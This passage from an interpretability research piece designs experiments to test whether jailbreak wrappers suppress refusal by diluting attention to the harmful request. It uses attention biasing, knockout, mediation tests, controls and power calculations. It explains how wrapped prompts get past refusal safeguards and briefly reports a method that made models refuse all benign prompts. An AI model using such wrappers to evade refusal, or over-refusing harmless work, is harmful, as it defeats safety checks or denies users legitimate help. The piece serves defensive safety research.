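The most direct test raises the request's share of attention to what it was without the wrapper. Let $s_0$ be a head's share on the request alone and $s$ its share inside the wrapper. Adding a bias $b$ to the attention logit of every request token multiplies their total weight, before the softmax normalises it, by $e^{b}$. The odds $s/(1-s)$ grow by the same factor, so the new share equals $s_0$ when

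$$
b=\ln\frac{s_0}{1-s_0}-\ln\frac{s}{1-s}=\operatorname{logit}(s_0)-\operatorname{logit}(s).
$$

In the earlier example with equal logits, the wrapper reduced the request's share from 20/30 (67%) to 20/230 (8.7%). The odds fell from 2 to 2/21, so the bias is $\ln 21\approx 3.04$. The formula works for any pattern of logits because it depends only on the two measured shares.

The closest existing method is SpotLight, which *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) introduced to make models follow instructions better. It raises a chosen passage's share of attention towards a target by adding a bias equal to the logarithm of target share over current share. The paper proves that the resulting share always falls somewhat short of the target. In the example, the bias would be $\ln 7.67\approx 2.04$ and the share would reach only 42%. A shortfall does little harm when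 the aim is to emphasise an instruction, but in this test it could make a true attention explanation look false.

Venkateswaran and Contractor also used SpotLight to emphasise a system message that told models to refuse certain topics. Refusals of harmful WildJailbreak prompts rose by 6.2% on average, with little change for benign ones. PASTA, an older method that applies a fixed bias to selected heads, made Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B refuse all the benign prompts. These results concern attention to an instruction to refuse, which may affect refusal even if attention to the request doesn't.

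*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) compares methods that set a target share of attention with methods that apply a fixed bias. A target is better for testing wrappers because heads lose different amounts of attention, so a fixed bias would overcorrect some and undercorrect others. Gautam and colleagues found that biasing attention had weak effects on wrapped requests, but they did not report whether the bias restored any head's share to its value for the plain request.

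Several details affect the result:

- The bias has to be recalculated in each layer, because restoring attention in one layer changes the states from which the next layer computes its logits.
- Some methods cap the bias to protect the quality of the text, as *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026) does. A cap of 4 would leave the request short after a 1,000-token wrapper, which needs 4.62 in the equal-logit example. The share would reach 52% instead of 67%.
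- Restoring the request's share does not restore the attention sink. In the earlier example where the first token takes 80% of a head's attention, the wrapper reduces the request's share from 13.8% to 5.8%. After restoration, the wrapper still has 53% of the attention, down from 58%, and the head still copies its content.

The edit may also need to continue into the first words of the response. Kwon restored the harm signal while a model wrote its answer under a different kind of jailbreak. Restoring it in the first half of a short window at the start of the response brought refusal back to 42%, but restoring it in the second half brought refusal back to only 6%, even at double strength.

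The reverse edit subtracts the bias from a plain prompt, so that the request gets the same share of attention as it would in the wrapper. If losing attention is enough to produce an answer, the model should refuse less often even without the wrapper.

### Changing attention and content separately

Raising the request's share of attention necessarily lowers the wrapper's. If the model then refused again, it could be because it received more of the request or less of the wrapper. An experiment would have to change the attention weights and the copied content separately to tell these explanations apart.

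Any change in a head's output can be split in this way, as *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) does for concepts that its researchers injected into a model. With $\mathbf{v}_j=W_{OV}\mathbf{x}_j$ for the content copied from token $j$,

$$
\Delta\mathbf{o}=\underbrace{\sum_j A^{\text{wrapper}}_{nj}\,\Delta\mathbf{v}_j}_{\text{change in content}}+\underbrace{\sum_j \Delta A_{nj}\,\mathbf{v}^{\text{neutral}}_j}_{\text{change in attention}} .
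$$

How much of the lost output is attributed to attention and how much to content depends on which is changed first. Suppose a head gives the request 40% of its attention in neutral text and copies content of strength 1, for an output of 0.4. In the wrapper, it gives the request 20% and copies content of strength 0.5, for an output of 0.1. If attention is changed first, it accounts for 0.2 of the loss and content accounts for 0.1. Changing content first reverses these shares.

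Running all four combinations avoids having to choose an order. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* to study how models learn a task from examples in the prompt. They ran a model with and without attention between the examples, then combined the query-key activity from one run with the values from the other. Better-directed attention improved the model's representation of the task most consistently, while the effect of changed content varied.

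For wrappers, the neutral prompt is a convenient source of attention values because it has the same length as the wrapped prompt. The words around the request differ, though, so copying the whole attention pattern token by token would be arbitrary. It makes more sense to transfer the shares of attention that go to the request, the surrounding text and the template, and keep the wrapped run's relative weights within each part.

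If transferring attention patterns from one prompt to another failed to change the model's response, that might not rule out the attention explanation. *Look Before You Leap* (2023) gave every head in a model the attention pattern it had when answering a different question. The model then gave that question's answer with an average probability of only 0.14, even though the task was to retrieve information from the text. The paper suggests that MLPs may supply what the attention patterns lack.

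Experimenters can also scale a token's value vector, which changes only that token's contribution to a head's output, whereas changing an attention logit alters every token's weight through the softmax. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) scaled up the value vectors of system instructions and scaled down those of conflicting user instructions. Models that had followed the system's instruction less than 18% of the time then followed it up to 92% of the time.

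This lets researchers test starvation by itself. In the equal-logit example, multiplying what the head copies from the request by 7.67 would offset the fall in attention from 67% to 8.7% and leave the wrapper's contribution unchanged. If refusal returns, the model lacked information about the request. If it returns only when researchers shrink the wrapper's contribution, the wrapper's content was suppressing refusal.

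### Cutting one route

*Attention knockout* stops one chosen set of tokens from attending to another. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used it in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to trace how a model completes a sentence such as "Beats Music is owned by". Across a window of neighbouring layers, they set the relevant attention logits to minus infinity, which makes the attention weights zero. Blocking the last token from attending to the subject, "Beats Music", in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words had its main effect in earlier layers.

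The same method can test the assumption that refusal depends on the assistant-start tokens attending directly to the request. In a plain prompt with text after the request, researchers would block that attention. If the model still refuses, information about the harm must reach those tokens by another route, such as through the text in between, and direct attention matters less than the attention explanation requires. Blocking that route as well should then stop the refusal. Researchers could also block the request's tokens from attending to a persona placed before them, to test whether the persona works by changing how the model represents the request.

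Knocking out attention to the wrapper itself is less useful, because the wrapper's weight shifts to the remaining tokens. In the equal-logit example, the request's share rises from 8.7% back to 67%, so the edit removes the wrapper's content and restores the request's lost attention at the same time.

Every attention knockout needs to be compared with knockouts of other connections. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) used random connections as controls in small models trained to match brackets. Linear probes could read several properties of the sequence from the models' states. Removing the directions for bracket depth and distance barely affected accuracy, but accuracy collapsed when attention to the one bracket that mattered was blocked.

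### Following the effect to the refusal

A *mediation* test estimates how much of the wrapper's effect on refusal passes through the lost attention. Let $R$ be the refusal rate on harmful requests, with the restored share set to its value in neutral text:

$$
\text{fraction through attention}=\frac{R_{\text{restored}}-R_{\text{wrapper}}}{R_{\text{neutral}}-R_{\text{wrapper}}} .
$$

If the model refuses 90% of harmful requests in neutral text, 20% in the wrapper, and 55% in the wrapper with the request's share of attention restored, then restoring that share recovers 35 of the 70 percentage points lost, or half.

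The fractions of the effect attributed to different causes need not add up to one. If refusal depends on a threshold, either restoring the lost attention or removing a new role might be enough to bring refusal back, and each cause would then appear to account for the entire effect.

Researchers should also test whether lost attention prevents refusal by reducing information about harm. If so, restoring attention should increase the difference between harmful and benign requests at the assistant-start tokens. Refusal should not return if researchers restore attention but hold that difference at the value it has with the wrapper text. If refusal returns anyway, attention affects it by some route other than information about harm.

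A *dose-response* test applies the bias in steps. In the example, raising the bias from 0 to 3.04 in four equal steps gives the request 8.7%, 17%, 30%, 48% and 67% of the attention. A single response may switch suddenly from answer to refusal, but the refusal rate over many requests should rise with the request's share of attention. If refusal appears only when the request gets much more attention than it had in the plain prompt, the edit is probably compensating for some other fault.

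### Controls and unnatural states

A control should match the real edit in everything except its target. If the edit restores the request's share of attention, one control raises the share of an equally long stretch of the wrapper by the same amount. Another restores the request's share in randomly chosen heads from the same layers, using heads where the request had lost a similar amount of attention. Repeating this with a hundred random groups of heads would show how the selected heads rank against them. Researchers should also check that the model still produces coherent text under the control, because Yin, Han and Li found that editing random heads tended to produce less stable text than making the same edits to selected ones.

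Experiments that edit along a direction need a control that uses random directions of the same length. When Kwon restored refusal, random directions at right angles to the harm direction produced between a third and a half of the raw effect. The remainder was too large to be chance, but a study without that control would have attributed the whole effect to harm.

Even a well-controlled edit can put a model into a state that no prompt would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often do this. In their simplest example, a model's natural states all lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Swapping attention and content between runs mixes natural states in a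 similar way.

Such a state doesn't undermine a conclusion if the unnatural part doesn't affect later layers, but it can mislead if it activates a dormant pathway. Grant and colleagues stress that whether an unnatural state matters depends on the claim being tested.

Researchers can at least measure how far an edit moves the model's internal states from their usual range. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), edited states had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the unedited ones and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long, both within the range of ordinary variation. The same edit at the next token left the states equally close to the originals but recovered none of the model's stated confidence, compared with 24.3% at the token of interest. If general disruption had caused the recovery, it would probably have appeared at both tokens. When researchers restore attention share, the share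 in the plain prompt is a natural limit. A limit matters because the output became incoherent when Venkateswaran and Contractor set an extreme target for attention to instructions.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what each explanation predicts on its own. Unless otherwise noted, each cell compares refusal of harmful requests with refusal under the unedited wrapped prompt. "Failed recognition" means the request's own tokens no longer mark it as harmful. "Recognition without refusal" means information about harm reaches the assistant-start tokens but something counteracts it. A tick marks a prediction that agrees with an existing result for readable wrappers, and a cross marks one that conflicts with such a result.

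| Test | Dilution | Redirection | Failed recognition | Recognition without refusal | Change of role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the wrapper with neutral text | Stays low | Returns | Returns | Returns | Returns |
| Compare the request's share in answered and refused cases | Lower if answered | Lower if answered | Same | Same | Same |
| Compare harmful and benign requests at their own tokens | Still differ ✓ | Still differ ✓ | Differ little ✗ | Still differ ✓ | Still differ ✓ |
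| Restore the request's share to its plain value | Returns | Returns | Stays low | Stays low | Stays low |
| Restore the share only to its value in neutral text | Stays low | Returns | Stays low | Stays low | Stays low |
| Restore the content copied from the request | Stays low | Stays low | Returns | Stays low | Stays low |
| Replace the content copied from the wrapper | Stays low | Stays low | Stays low | May return | Returns |
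| Remove heads that favour compliance | Stays low ✗ | Stays low ✗ | Stays low ✗ | Returns ✓ | May return ✓ |
| Restore the states at the assistant-start tokens | Returns ✓ | Returns ✓ | Returns ✓ | Returns ✓ | Returns ✓ |
| Change the role but keep the share | No change | No change | No change | No change | Changes |

The results for the request's own tokens and for the assistant-start states come from Chowdhury and colleagues, and the results for removing heads come from Gautam and colleagues. All the explanations predict the assistant-start result, so it can't help us choose between them. The crosses for dilution and redirection count against lost attention as the whole cause, but it could still be part of the cause.

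Two unmarked rows have partial evidence. Gautam and colleagues compared answered and refused cases, and Wei and colleagues tested reversed jailbreak rules, but neither study ran the exact test in the table. The table has no results for the experiments that would test lost attention directly by restoring the request's share of attention.

### How many requests?

Suppose a model refuses 20% of harmful requests inside a wrapper, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 35% when they restore attention. They run each request both ways, so only requests whose outcome changes provide evidence. If 18% of requests change from answer to refusal and 3% change back, the net rise is $d=0.15$ and the proportion that changes is $q=0.21$. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, the number of requests is about

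$$
n=\frac{\bigl(1.96\sqrt{q}+0.84\sqrt{q-d^{2}}\bigr)^{2}}{d^{2}}
=\frac{(0.898+0.364)^{2}}{0.0225}\approx 71 .
$$

If the two conditions used different requests, each group would need about 135. Detecting a smaller effect, where 8% of requests change to refusal and 3% change back, takes about 343 requests even when both conditions use the same ones. With the same requests in both conditions, the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench are enough to detect the larger effect but not the smaller one. AdvBench has enough for the smaller one.

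Results from Luo and colleagues show why pairing helps. Wrapping changed 23 of Llama's outcomes from failure to a harmful answer and one in the opposite direction. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about three times in a million.

A request that is easy to refuse in one wrapper may be easy to refuse in another, so results from the same request in different wrappers shouldn't be counted as independent samples. A claim about wrappers in general also requires testing many wrappers, no matter how many requests are tested in each. With ten tests and several models, some differences will appear by chance, so the researchers should specify the main comparison in advance.

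### Results that would refute the attention explanation

The clearest refutation would be a model that still answers a harmful request after researchers restore all the attention the request lost to the wrapper. They would need to confirm that the request's share of attention returned to its plain-prompt level in the heads that matter for refusal. They would also need to show that restoring attention can bring back refusal. They could artificially lower the share in a plain prompt until the model stops refusing, then restore it with the same method. If refusal returns in the plain prompt but not in the wrapped one, lost attention can't be what keeps the model answering.

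Researchers could also lower the share of attention on a harmful request in a plain prompt to the level measured when the request is wrapped. If the model still refused, that would count heavily against the explanation. Lost attention might still contribute, but it would not be enough on its own to make the model answer.

Another test compares the wrapper with neutral text. If neutral text lowers the request's share of attention as much as the wrapper does in each head, but the model still refuses with the neutral text, then neither dilution nor redirection explains the wrapper's effect. If the wrapper takes more attention than neutral text but refusal depends only on the role the wrapper describes, then redirection occurs but does not determine whether the model refuses.

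A nonsignificant result would not refute the explanation, because a small study can miss a large effect. The researchers should decide beforehand what effect would be too small to matter, perhaps five percentage points, and test enough requests to rule out anything larger. The explanation would gain strong support if restoring the request's natural share of attention made the model refuse harmful requests again but not benign ones, if larger increases in attention restored more refusals, and if the controls had little effect.

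### Running the tests responsibly

Researchers can run these experiments without creating new jailbreaks, using harmful requests from AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench and wrappers from published research. They can leave out the most dangerous topics, such as weapons of mass harm, because the mechanism should be visible on milder requests. They also don't need to tune wrappers for success, since a wrapper that sometimes fails is more informative here.

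The tests need access to a model's internals, which most commercial systems don't provide, so open models run on local machines are the natural choice. Fast attention software never stores the full table of attention weights, so editing attention requires a slower version. Zeng and colleagues found that this can make generation up to 2.4 times slower, which is manageable for models with around 8 billion parameters.

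Chowdhury and colleagues ran their jailbreak tests only on local open models and reported totals without printing harmful answers. They also recommended access controls for code that others could run. A study of attention could also limit the harmful text it produces by scoring refusal from the opening words of each answer and generating full answers only for the sample needed to measure harmful compliance.

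Benign prompts need checking too. Chowdhury and colleagues later found that one of their 520 benign AdvBench counterparts still contained a harmful request and another was malformed. Removing both pairs changed each result in their reserved tests by at most 0.81 percentage points, but a few such errors in a small experiment could look like an increase in benign refusals.
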